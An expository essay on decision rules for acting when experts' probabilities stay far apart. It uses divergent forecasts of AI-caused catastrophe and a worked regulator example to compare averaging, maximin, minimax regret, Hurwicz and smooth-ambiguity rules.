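# Decision rules for acting when experts disagree and will not converge

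## The problem: experts whose probabilities stay apart

Textbook decision theory starts from a single set of probabilities. Someone choosing among several options lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a loss, and takes the option with the smallest average loss. Governments, central banks and charitable foundations often have no single set to use, because the experts they consult give probabilities that differ by a large factor, even after hearing all the arguments. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and planners have proposed rules for acting despite the disagreement, but these rules can recommend opposite actions given the same expert opinions.

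Forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) show how far apart probabilities can be. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a group of sceptics who put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a group of concerned forecasters who put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high. Both figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), a study in which eleven people from each camp debated the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The organisers picked participants who disagreed strongly, so the ratio doesn't measure the spread among experts at large. Besides extinction, their question also counted a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, still about 167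 times apart.

### Whether the gap persists

None of the more recent surveys repeats the 2023 question, though several ask similar ones. AI Impacts polled AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower quartile for a researcher survey of that date as 1%. The upper quartile is therefore about 25 times the lower, even within one profession. Only a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

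Estimates from 2026 are harder to compare with the earlier ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a milder event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Between May and June, the median expert put its probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe of that size, Hadshar reports 2022 forecasts of 2.13% from superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 12% from domain experts, neither tied to a scenario. The two ranges are similar, but the 2026 figures come from one group under two scenarios, so they don't show how far apart the camps now are.

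Individual experts' estimates have become more prominent but no better supported. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) criticises that figure as having no data behind it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. The 250-fold ratio therefore dates from 2023, and no 2026 figure replaces it. The December 2024 survey found a smaller spread that is still wide enough to change what a policymaker should do, and none of the 2026 figures is evidence that it has closed.

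### What makes a disagreement irreducible

Here, a disagreement is irreducible if neither discussion nor any evidence that arrives before the decision deadline will settle it. For example, if two experts will not agree until the facts are in in 2060, their disagreement is irreducible for a minister who must decide this year.

Some apparent disagreement comes only from wording, and better questions can remove it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these estimates are less far from the sceptics' 0.001 for the rest of the century than they appear.

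Disagreement often persists even when questions are carefully worded. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament that gave specialists and superforecasters four months of discussion and an incentive to share their best arguments. Neither group persuaded the other to any material degree. Disagreement also persists in other fields, though less strongly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had run joint studies with their intellectual opponents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

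A theorem by Robert Aumann makes lasting disagreement between experts look odd. It concerns Bayesian agents, who use the rules of probability to update their beliefs on new evidence. If they are rational, start from identical priors (their probabilities before any evidence), and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and current probabilities, then their current probabilities must be equal. When experts still disagree, at least one of these assumptions is false. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies identical priors as the doubtful assumption. Two people with different priors can interpret the same evidence correctly and still reach very different probabilities.

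Karger and colleagues instead favour the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their view, and do so more freely when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. In their data, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. A decision maker who suspected bias could give less weight to the side they thought biased, but they still would not know the right probability for 2100, and any scores that might help them estimate it will come too late.

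### Terms

An *expert distribution* consists of the probabilities that one expert, or one expert's model, assigns to the possible outcomes. When there are only two outcomes, one probability determines the other, so the sceptics' 0.001 for catastrophe implies 0.999 for no catastrophe. A *credal set* is the set of distributions that a decision maker takes seriously. It may contain only the experts' own distributions or also all mixtures of them, which here means every probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.25. The *expected loss* of an option is its average loss, weighted by the probabilities in one distribution. An option therefore has one expected loss for each distribution in the set.

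*Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probabilities are right, whereas *risk* involves known probabilities. Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. Suppose someone has seen three of its faces, one marked with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, and these four possibilities form a credal set. If they had seen all six faces, they would know the chance and face only risk. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ambiguity, because there is no history of repeated events from which to learn the probabilities.

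*Deep uncertainty* is the broadest of these terms. It means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to outcomes, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

### A regulator with three options

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to leave a new technology alone, require safeguards or restrict it strictly. The losses in the table are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

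| Option | Loss without a catastrophe | Loss with a catastrophe | Expected loss, sceptics (p = 0.001) | Expected loss, concerned (p = 0.25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave alone | 0 | 1000 | **1** | 250 |
| Require safeguards | 20 | 500 | 20.48 | 140 |
| Restrict strictly | 100 | 100 | 100 | **100** |

The "with a catastrophe" column covers the case where the technology would cause a disaster if left unregulated. Safeguards lead to a loss of 20 if the technology is harmless and limit the total loss to 500 if it is dangerous. Strict restriction leads to a loss of 100 in both cases, because it prevents the disaster but also forgoes the benefits. The sceptics' expected loss with safeguards is 0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 500 = 20.48, and the other expected losses are calculated the same way.

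If each group minimises expected loss using its own probability, the sceptics would leave the technology alone and the concerned would restrict it. Both groups rank safeguards second. Leaving the technology alone is best for any probability below 1 in 26 (about 3.8%), safeguards are best between there and 1 in 6 (about 16.7%), and restriction is best above that. Using the final medians of the 2023 study, 0.12% and 20%, would not change either group's choice. At the researcher survey's quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, the best options are leaving the technology alone, safeguards and restriction, respectively.

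The table assumes that the probabilities describe the danger if nobody intervenes, and that they stay the same whichever option the regulator takes. Real forecasts may not meet these conditions. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some optimists probably expect governments to curb the technology. Their low probabilities already take that regulation into account, so they cannot be used to argue against it.

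The example also holds values fixed, so both groups accept the same losses and differ only over p. Outside the example, a dispute over probabilities is easy to confuse with a dispute over how bad the outcomes are. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant from the sceptical camp who thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response. In the table, those probabilities lead to opposite policies. Multiplying the three losses in the catastrophe column by 20, however, makes restriction the best option at both probabilities. A person who weighs catastrophe that heavily disagrees with the regulator about the losses rather than the probabilities, and no forecasting study could resolve that disagreement.

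### Why averaging is not neutral

The regulator could average the two probabilities and proceed as if there were one expert, but the decision would then depend on which average it used. The arithmetic mean of 0.001 and 0.25 is 0.1255. At that probability, the expected loss is 125.5 for leaving alone, 80.24 for safeguards and 100 for restriction, so the regulator should require safeguards. Another option is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, here 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 0.0183, which is a probability of about 0.018. The expected loss is then about 18 for leaving alone, 29 for safeguards and 100 for restriction, so the regulator should do nothing.

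Individual forecasters face the same choice when they are torn between their own estimates. One contributor to forecasts by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) wavered between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric average, which is 2%. The ordinary average is 10.1%. In the regulator's table, 2% means leaving alone and 10.1% means safeguards.

An advantage of the arithmetic mean is that an option's expected loss is exactly the average of the two groups' expected losses, as 125.5 is halfway between 1 and 250. Lohn prefers logarithmic pooling, which with equal weights and two outcomes amounts to the geometric mean of the odds. This is partly because it has external Bayesianity, meaning that if the groups agree on how strongly new evidence favors each outcome, updating before or after pooling gives the same result. Suppose both groups consider a new finding three times as likely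 in a dangerous world as in a safe one. If the groups update and the regulator then takes the arithmetic mean, the probability of a dangerous world is 25.1%. If the regulator averages first and then updates, it is 30.1%. With the geometric mean of the odds, it is 5.2% in either order.

The two averages also react differently to extreme opinions. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 12.55% to 12.5%, while the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.8% to about 0.06%. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the highest one, but a very low estimate can sharply reduce the geometric mean.

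Giving the two groups equal weight is also a judgement about how credible each one is. With arithmetic averaging, the regulator should leave the technology alone if the concerned group gets less than about 15% of the weight, and restrict it if that group gets more than about 67%. With geometric averaging of the odds, these thresholds are about 63% and 91%. The number of people a survey happened to reach on each side is a poor substitute for judging each group's credibility.

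One could also refuse to use the numbers at all. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates don't come from any validated model or method, and that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The complaint about method is fair. But the regulator still has to choose, and doing nothing has the lowest expected loss in the table only if the probability is below 1 in 26. A defender of this position can reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions, whatever the probability, but that is also a decision rule and needs a defence like any other.

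### What evidence can show about a rule

A theorem can show that a rule follows from certain conditions, or that two attractive conditions are incompatible, but people may still reject the conditions. Aumann's proof is valid, yet experts go on disagreeing because its premises do not describe them. Philosophers argue about the premises, often by constructing a case in which a rule recommends something absurd. This works on people who agree that the recommendation is absurd, but others may accept it and keep the rule.

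Experiments record how people choose when their advisers disagree. The results offer evidence about whether the public will accept a rule and whether officials will follow it under pressure, but a common way of choosing can still be a mistake. Numerical models show what each rule would recommend and how much would be lost if one or another expert were right. They are larger versions of the regulator's table and depend just as heavily on their inputs. In that table, if the loss from strict restriction were 150 instead of 100, even the concerned group would prefer safeguards.

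The record of institutions that have used a rule, or something close to it, shows whether people can carry it out, how much time and staff it takes, and where they depart from it. It seldom shows that the rule chose well, because nobody observes what would have happened under the rejected option. This problem is severe for rare disasters. Suppose the regulator leaves the technology alone and nothing happens by 2100. The sceptics gave that result a probability of 0.999 and the concerned gave it 0.75, so decades of safety would shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only about 1.33.

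## Rules that use the set of expert distributions without weights

Any average of the experts' probabilities requires weights, and the regulator may have no good basis for choosing them. Several rules avoid this problem by using only the credal set. Some return a list of acceptable options, which can be long, while others select a single option unless there is a tie.

In the formulas below, L(a, p) is the expected loss of option a when the probability of catastrophe is p, and C is the credal set, which may or may not include mixtures of the two groups' probabilities. The table shows each rule applied to the regulator's three options, with the acceptable ones in bold.

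| Rule | Leave alone | Require safeguards | Restrict strictly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximality | **keep** | **keep** | **keep** |
| E-admissibility, the two groups only | **keep** | reject | **keep** |
| E-admissibility, all mixtures | **keep** | **keep** | **keep** |
| Maximin (largest expected loss) | 250 | 140 | **100** |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 150 | **40** | 99 |
| Hurwicz, half the weight on the worst case | 125.5 | **80.24** | 100 |

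### Rules that can keep several options

*Maximality* rejects option a only if some single option b has L(b, p) < L(a, p) for every p in C. The statistician Peter Walley developed it for sets of probabilities, and the economist Amartya Sen defended the same idea for incomplete rankings in general. In the example, the concerned group and the sceptics rank the three options in opposite orders, so no option beats another under both distributions and maximality keeps all three. It would reject a total ban that cost 150 in every case, since both groups would expect strict restriction to cost less.

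*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares maximality with a weaker test called interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its smallest expected loss is larger than some other option's largest expected loss. No option it rejects can be maximal, so it is a quick way to shorten a long list. With 100 policies, interval dominance requires calculating 200 best or worst expectations, while maximality requires 9,900.

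*E-admissibility*, advocated by the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps an option if it is best under at least one distribution. Formally, option a is kept if some p in C satisfies L(a, p) ≤ L(b, p) for every other option b. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, and the two rules always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are three. If C contains only the two groups' probabilities, E-admissibility rejects safeguards, because neither group ranks them first. If C also contains all mixtures of the two, it keeps safeguards, because they are best when the probability is between 3.8% and 16.7%.

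### Whether mixtures belong in the set

E-admissibility is the only rule in the table whose result can change when the set includes mixtures of the experts' distributions. An option's expected loss is a straight-line function of p, so if b beats a at 0.001 and at 0.25, it beats a at every probability in between. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) includes the general result that a set of distributions and the set of all its mixtures produce the same unanimous preferences. An option's largest expected loss and largest regret always occur at one end of the range.

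An option that no expert ranks first could reasonably be rejected if a lottery between the other options did better under every distribution. No such lottery exists in the regulator's problem. The alternative to safeguards would be a lottery between leaving alone and strict restriction. The sceptics would prefer this lottery to safeguards only if it gave leaving alone a probability above about 80%, and the concerned would prefer it only if that probability were below about 27%.

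The only remaining argument against safeguards is that no expert ranks them first, which is a weak argument if the regulator is unsure which group is right. A regulator who gives the concerned group a 40% chance of being right should put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%, and safeguards are the best option at that probability. The set should therefore include mixtures of the experts' distributions whenever it describes the regulator's own uncertainty. Leaving them out makes sense only if the regulator must be able to name an expert who would have made the same choice, and that requirement rules out compromises that every expert ranks second.

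The philosopher Martin Peterson proposes an *ecumenical principle* for conflicting advice: a precautionary assessment should consider every expert's view, not only the most prominent ones. It is a rule for belief rather than action. A decision maker must believe what every expert believes, may believe what some experts believe, and may not believe what none believes. Peterson uses outright belief rather than probabilities because an average of the experts' probabilities would look more precise than the evidence behind it. A credal set avoids that problem because it keeps 0.001 and 0.25 separate.

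Allowing people to believe what some experts believe is also hard to reconcile with the principle's purpose, because a minister could adopt the most influential expert's opinion and ignore all the others. If the regulator applied the same three conditions to actions, the result would be E-admissibility with the two groups only, which would permit leaving alone and strict restriction but forbid safeguards. Adopting the whole credal set respects the principle better, but the regulator would still need a rule for choosing.

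### Maximin

*Maximin* selects the option that minimises the largest value of L(a, p) over all p in C. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases where no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. In the example, the largest expected losses are 250, 140 and 100, so maximin selects strict restriction of the technology.

None of the three options does better in a catastrophe than without one, so each option's expected loss is largest at the highest probability in C. Maximin therefore gives the same answer as accepting the concerned group's forecast. The sceptics could lower their estimate to one in a million without changing the result, but if the concerned group lowered its estimate to 10%, the largest expected losses would be 100, 68 and 100, and maximin would select safeguards.

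Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), and published the proof in 1989. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because black and red would both have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Someone who considers a range of proportions and judges each bet by its worst expected result would have these preferences.

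Their conditions are the following:

- The decision maker can rank any two options, and the ranking is transitive.
- Small enough changes in the chances do not reverse a strict preference.
- An option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion).
- Mixing two options with the same sure result, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better (certainty-independence).

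Expected-loss theory has a stronger version of the last condition, called *independence*, which allows mixing with any option. Maximin does not require independence, because mixing can work as a hedge. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate this with two bets, one paying 1 if a certain state occurs and the other paying 1 if it does not. Someone with no information about the state might consider the bets equally good. Independence would then imply that half of each bet is no better than either bet alone, but half of each pays 0.5 for certain, which a cautious person can reasonably prefer.

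A maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%, and the decision maker can choose among six gambles. Maximin selects a sure payment of 2.35. Another gamble pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the second gamble 20% of the time and the third 80% of the time gives an average of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, so a maximin decision maker who is willing to randomise would never take the sure payment.

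### Minimax regret

The regret of option a under p is R(a, p) = L(a, p) − min_b L(b, p), where b ranges over all options. *Minimax regret* selects the option whose largest regret over all p in C is smallest.

| Option | Regret, sceptics | Regret, concerned | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave alone | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Require safeguards | 19.48 | 40 | **40** |
| Restrict strictly | 99 | 0 | 99 |

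The rule selects safeguards because neither group considers them a large mistake. Unlike with maximin, the sceptics' opinion affects the result, because their low probability makes the regret from strict restriction high.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1954. His original version measures regret in each possible outcome rather than under each distribution (Denœux, 2019, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*), so the regulator would ignore the experts' probabilities. It recommends strict restriction, whose largest regret is 100, if there is no catastrophe, while the other two options have largest regrets of 900 and 400, if there is one. The version in the table above corresponds to the one that Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) define for a credal set in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*. They prove that the single option it selects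 is always maximal, because any option that beat it under every distribution would also have a smaller largest regret.

Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin here, though it also depends on the highest estimate. Suppose the sceptics' estimate stays at 0.001 while the concerned group's varies. Maximin switches options when the concerned group's estimate reaches about 3.8% and again at about 16.7%, the same points as expected loss. Minimax regret switches at about 7.6% and 37%.

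If the regulator can randomise, the largest regret falls further. Choosing safeguards with about 83% probability and strict restriction with about 17% makes both groups' expected regret about 33, compared with 40 for safeguards alone. Few regulators could defend deciding by lottery, but they might get a similar result if they could restrict about a sixth of the technology's uses and the losses were proportional.

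Minimax regret satisfies the independence condition that maximin violates. If the regulator mixes every available option with the same alternative, half and half, all the regrets halve and their order stays the same. But minimax regret violates *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding or removing a third option should not change which of two options is better. A new option can change the benchmark used to calculate the others' regret, though only if it is the best option under some distribution in C. Maximin satisfies this condition because each option's score depends only on its own losses.

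Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses these violations to define ambiguity from behaviour. A decision maker perceives ambiguity where the presence of other options affects their choice. This dependence may or may not be a serious fault, but neither rule satisfies every condition that expected-loss theory does.

### Between the worst case and the best

The *Hurwicz rule*, which economists call *alpha-maxmin* when they apply it to a credal set, uses both the largest and smallest expected losses of each option. It selects the option that minimises α × (largest L(a, p)) + (1 − α) × (smallest L(a, p)), where α is between 0 and 1 and measures pessimism. Setting α to 1 gives maximin, and setting it to 0 gives *maximax*, which selects the option with the best expected result under any distribution in the set, here leaving the technology alone.

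In the regulator's problem, the rule amounts to ordinary weighting. For every option, the concerned group's expected loss is the largest and the sceptics' is the smallest (for strict restriction the two are equal). Choosing α therefore means choosing the concerned group's weight in an arithmetic average. With α at 0.5, the regulator requires safeguards, as with equal weights.

The Hurwicz rule differs from fixed weighting only if the group that expects the larger loss is not the same for every option. Suppose there is a fourth option, a defence programme that loses 110 if the technology is harmless and 40 if it is dangerous. The sceptics expect it to lose 109.93 and the concerned expect 92.5. If the regulator gives 90% of the weight to the concerned group, the programme's average loss is about 94, which is lower than the 100 from strict restriction. But the Hurwicz rule with α at 0.9 gives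 the programme a score of about 108, because the worst case now comes from the sceptics, so the rule still favours strict restriction. No fixed pair of weights can reproduce this change in which group's estimate counts most. The smooth ambiguity model also penalises disagreement, but it starts from explicit weights on the experts.

Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz gave a theoretical reason to consider only the best and worst outcomes of each option. Their theorem, as Denœux presents it, shows that only these matter to a decision maker who knows nothing about which outcome will occur, given four conditions and some regularity assumptions. The first condition is that shrinking the list of options should not change the choice among those that remain acceptable. The others are that relabelling options or outcomes should make no difference, that deleting a duplicate outcome should make none either,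 and that the choice should respect dominance.

The theorem does not say how to weigh those two outcomes, and it is a poor fit for a regulator who has expert forecasts. If the regulator in the example used only the outcomes and ignored the forecasts, α would take the place of the probability of catastrophe, with the same thresholds. The regulator would then have to choose the number that the experts were arguing about.

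### Completing the unanimity principle

According to the *unanimity principle*, if every distribution in C favours one option over another, the decision maker should too. The economist Truman Bewley developed a theory of choice around it. The principle is hard to object to when the experts share the decision maker's values, but it doesn't rank any of the regulator's three options above another.

Gilboa and colleagues address this by distinguishing two kinds of rational preference. A preference is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. They use the unanimity principle for objective rationality. It leaves gaps, and they show that maximin fills them if the final preferences meet two conditions, besides being complete, transitive and continuous:

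- *Consistency*: the decision maker follows every unanimous preference.
- *Default to Certainty*: when comparing an uncertain option with a sure result, the decision maker prefers the sure result unless every distribution makes the uncertain option at least as good.

The regulator's example illustrates the proof. Both groups expect leaving the technology alone to cost at most 250, so by Consistency leaving it alone is at least as good as a sure loss of 250. The concerned group would rather accept any sure loss below 250, so support for leaving it alone over such a loss is not unanimous, and Default to Certainty favours the sure loss. Leaving it alone is therefore exactly as bad as losing 250 for certain. By the same reasoning, safeguards are as bad as losing 140 for certain, while strict restriction costs 100 under either distribution. Transitivity then ranks restriction first, safeguards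 second and leaving the technology alone last, which is the maximin ranking.

*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) interprets the result as a procedure for a panel of experts. If the panel is unanimous, the decision maker follows it. Otherwise, the decision maker judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. One of the paper's examples is epidemiologists advising a prime minister in March 2020 on whether to impose a lockdown or aim for herd immunity. The procedure does not depend on how many experts hold each view, so one dissenter in a panel of a hundred can break unanimity and determine the outcome. It can also recommend plans that the decision maker will want to abandon when new information arrives.

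This argument depends mainly on Default to Certainty. Gilboa and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition, Caution, in a related theorem, and they acknowledge that it is much more demanding than Consistency. They also describe how a decision maker who keeps Consistency but accepts full independence instead of Caution simply minimises expected loss using one probability from C. The conditions do not determine which one, so the regulator could use 0.001, 0.1 or 0.25 and choose any of the three options without violating the unanimity principle.

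Support for strict restriction in particular therefore comes from the additional requirement that any expert's doubt count in favour of the option with a certain loss, not from the unanimity principle. In the example, restriction is that option only because the table fixes its loss at 100. If some experts expected a loss of 160 from restriction and the other figures stayed the same, its largest expected loss would exceed the 140 for safeguards, and maximin would select safeguards.

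### What an axiomatisation proves

An axiomatisation such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's proves that people's preferences meet certain conditions exactly when they choose as if they were applying maximin to some set of distributions. This makes the rule easier to assess, because people can examine separately each condition they would have to accept. Anyone who rejects maximin must reject at least one of these conditions.

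Gilboa and colleagues describe their axioms as only a suggestion, and say that which ones people accept may depend on culture or personality. A regulator who thinks hedging has no special value will want full independence, while one who must explain each decision as the list of options changes may care more about independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each can use the theorems to see which rules are still available.

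Gilboa and colleagues point out that the set in the 1989 theorem comes from the decision maker's preferences and need not match any probabilities that someone else, such as an expert, provides. A regulator who privately considers only probabilities between 0.1% and 3% meets every maximin condition and leaves the technology alone, whatever the concerned group says. The completion theorem ties the set to the unanimity principle, but somebody still has to decide whose distributions count towards unanimity.

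None of the axioms determines which experts belong on the panel, and that decision can matter more than the choice between rules. Suppose a new expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 40%. If the regulator admits this expert, the largest regret from safeguards rises from 40 to 112, while the largest regret from strict restriction stays at 99. Minimax regret then selects strict restriction, as maximin already did.

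## Rules that weight the experts and penalise their spread

Maximin and minimax regret depend on the most extreme experts in the set, however little anyone trusts them. The regulator could instead average expected losses, giving the new expert who said 40% only 5% of the weight and splitting the rest equally between the sceptics and the concerned. Safeguards would still have the lowest average loss, about 87. But plain averaging ignores the spread of opinion, so it treats a panel split evenly between 0.1% and 25% exactly like a panel that agrees on 12.55%. Several rules weight the experts and also take account of their disagreement.

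### The smooth ambiguity model

The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the *smooth ambiguity model* in 2005. It scores each option in three steps:

1. Calculate the option's expected loss under each expert's distribution.
2. Apply a curved function φ to each expected loss, so that large ones count more than proportionally.
3. Average the results, using the experts' weights.

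The most common version, which *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) also uses, gives option a the score φ⁻¹(w₁φ(L₁) + w₂φ(L₂) + …), where L₁ is the first expert's expected loss from a and w₁ is that expert's weight. Applying the inverse, φ⁻¹, turns the score back into units of loss. If φ is a straight line, the score is the ordinary weighted average of the experts' expected losses. The more φ curves, the more the decision maker dislikes options on which the experts differ.

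The curve applies to expected losses, so it does not penalise ordinary risk. Suppose an option would lose either 0 or 200 on the toss of a fair coin. Both groups would expect it to lose 100, and it would score the same as strict restriction.

The table uses φ(L) = L^g, where a higher g means more aversion to disagreement. The scores assume equal weights. The last two columns show how the choice depends on the concerned group's share of the weight.

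| g | Leave alone | Require safeguards | Restrict strictly | Leaving alone wins if the concerned get less than | Restriction wins if the concerned get more than |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 125.5 | **80.24** | 100 | 15% | 67% |
| 2 | 176.8 | 100.05 | **100** | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 198.4 | 111.2 | **100** | 0.07% | 36% |
| 10 | 233.3 | 130.6 | **100** | almost 0 | 3.5% |

At g = 2 with equal weights, the score is the square root of the squared average loss plus the squared distance of either group from that average. The groups' average for safeguards is 80.24, and each group is 59.76 away from it, which gives a score of 100.05. Both groups expect strict restriction to lose 100, so it incurs no penalty for spread and wins by 0.05. As g grows, the scores approach the largest expected losses, which are 250, 140 and 100, and the rule becomes maximin over the experts with positive weight.

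The experts' forecasts do not determine g. The regulator could choose it by considering an option that one group expects to cause no loss and the other expects to cause a loss of 100, and asking what loss would be just as bad if both groups expected it. An answer of 50 means g = 1, about 71 means g = 2, and about 79 means g = 3.

It is hard to tell from a single decision whether a regulator trusts one group of experts more or is being cautious about their disagreement. A regulator who gives the concerned group 70% of the weight and uses a plain average restricts the technology, and so does one who weights the groups equally and sets g at 2. The two regulators choose differently on the defence programme from the previous section because the concerned group is more optimistic about it, expecting it to lose 92.5 while the sceptics expect 109.93. The first regulator scores the programme at about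 98 and switches to it, while the second scores it at about 102 and keeps the restriction.

The shape of the curve matters too. Suppose the regulator has to spend another 100 whatever it decides. That adds 100 to every loss and should not affect the choice, but with φ(L) = L² safeguards now score about 190 and restriction 200, so the decision switches from restriction to safeguards. An exponential curve, φ(L) = e^(λL), avoids this. Restriction then becomes the better choice when λ reaches about 0.012, whatever the fixed cost. Bommier and colleagues use the exponential form in their worked examples.

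### Weights on regret

A rule can also weight regret. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, with the most credible distribution weighted 1. Their rule multiplies an option's expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, then selects the option whose largest product is smallest. The rule reduces to minimising expected loss when there is only one distribution, and to unweighted minimax expected regret when all weights are 1.

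Halpern and Leung define regret differently from the previous section, which compared each option with the best choice for someone who knew which group was right. They compare each option with the best choice for someone who knew whether the catastrophe would happen, then average over the outcomes using the expert's probabilities. Safeguards have a regret of 20 if there is no catastrophe and 400 if there is one, so the concerned group's expected regret is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 400 = 115.

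| Option | Expected regret, sceptics | Expected regret, concerned | Largest, both weights 1 | Largest, concerned at 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave alone | 0.9 | 225 | 225 | 112.5 |
| Require safeguards | 20.38 | 115 | 115 | **57.5** |
| Restrict strictly | 99.9 | 75 | **99.9** | 99.9 |

With both weights at 1, the rule selects strict restriction, although the earlier version selected safeguards from the same forecasts. Anyone who recommends "minimax regret" therefore has to say which benchmark they mean. If the sceptics' weight stays at 1, the rule selects safeguards once the concerned group's weight drops below about 0.87, and leaving the technology alone once it drops below about 0.09.

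Weights also let the robot in an example from Halpern and Leung track how evidence changes the credibility of each distribution. The robot has fallen while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and believes that exactly one or exactly ten are broken. A passer-by tells it that the first 100 are intact, which was 90% likely if one cupcake is broken and only about 35% likely if ten are. If the robot updates each distribution separately, one still makes a single broken cupcake certain and the other still makes ten certain, so the set doesn't show that the second has become less credible. With weights, the robot multiplies each distribution's weight by the probability that distribution gave to the evidence, then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1. The ten-cupcake hypothesis ends up with a weight of about 0.39.

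A regulator could learn in the same way from a series of similar technologies, if each group applied its probability to each one separately. If the groups started with equal weights, one harmless technology would lower the concerned group's weight to 0.75 and change the choice from restriction to safeguards. After nine harmless technologies, the regulator would leave the next one alone. But Halpern and Leung restrict this method to observations that come from one stable process, and a catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't provide such observations.

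### Experts who conflict and experts who are vague

A credal set from 0.1% to 25% could come from two groups with precise and opposite views, or from two groups that agree the probability lies somewhere in that range. A rule that uses only the set cannot distinguish these cases. Gajdos and Vergnaud (2012), in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, propose a rule that takes the difference into account. Their 2009 working paper of the same title illustrates the difference with a company that is considering investing in a ski resort and asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy.

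| Situation | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Conflict | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shared vagueness | between 1/4 and 3/4 | between 1/4 and 3/4 |

The arithmetic mean treats the first two situations as the same. Merging the opinions into one range treats the last two as the same.

Gajdos and Vergnaud handle imprecision and conflict in separate steps. In the simplest version, with two experts and two possible outcomes, the decision maker first shrinks each expert's probability range towards its midpoint and evaluates the option at the worst probability left. A number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the range is kept, and so measures aversion to imprecision. The decision maker then takes a weighted average of the two evaluations, giving the worse one a weight of (1 + α)/2, where α, also between 0 and 1, measures aversion to conflict.

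A bet that pays 1 if a winter is snowy is worth 1/2 − α/4 under conflict and 1/2 − θ/4 under shared vagueness. A person whose α is larger than their θ would rather hear two vague experts who agree than two precise ones who contradict each other. The few early experiments on the subject found this preference.

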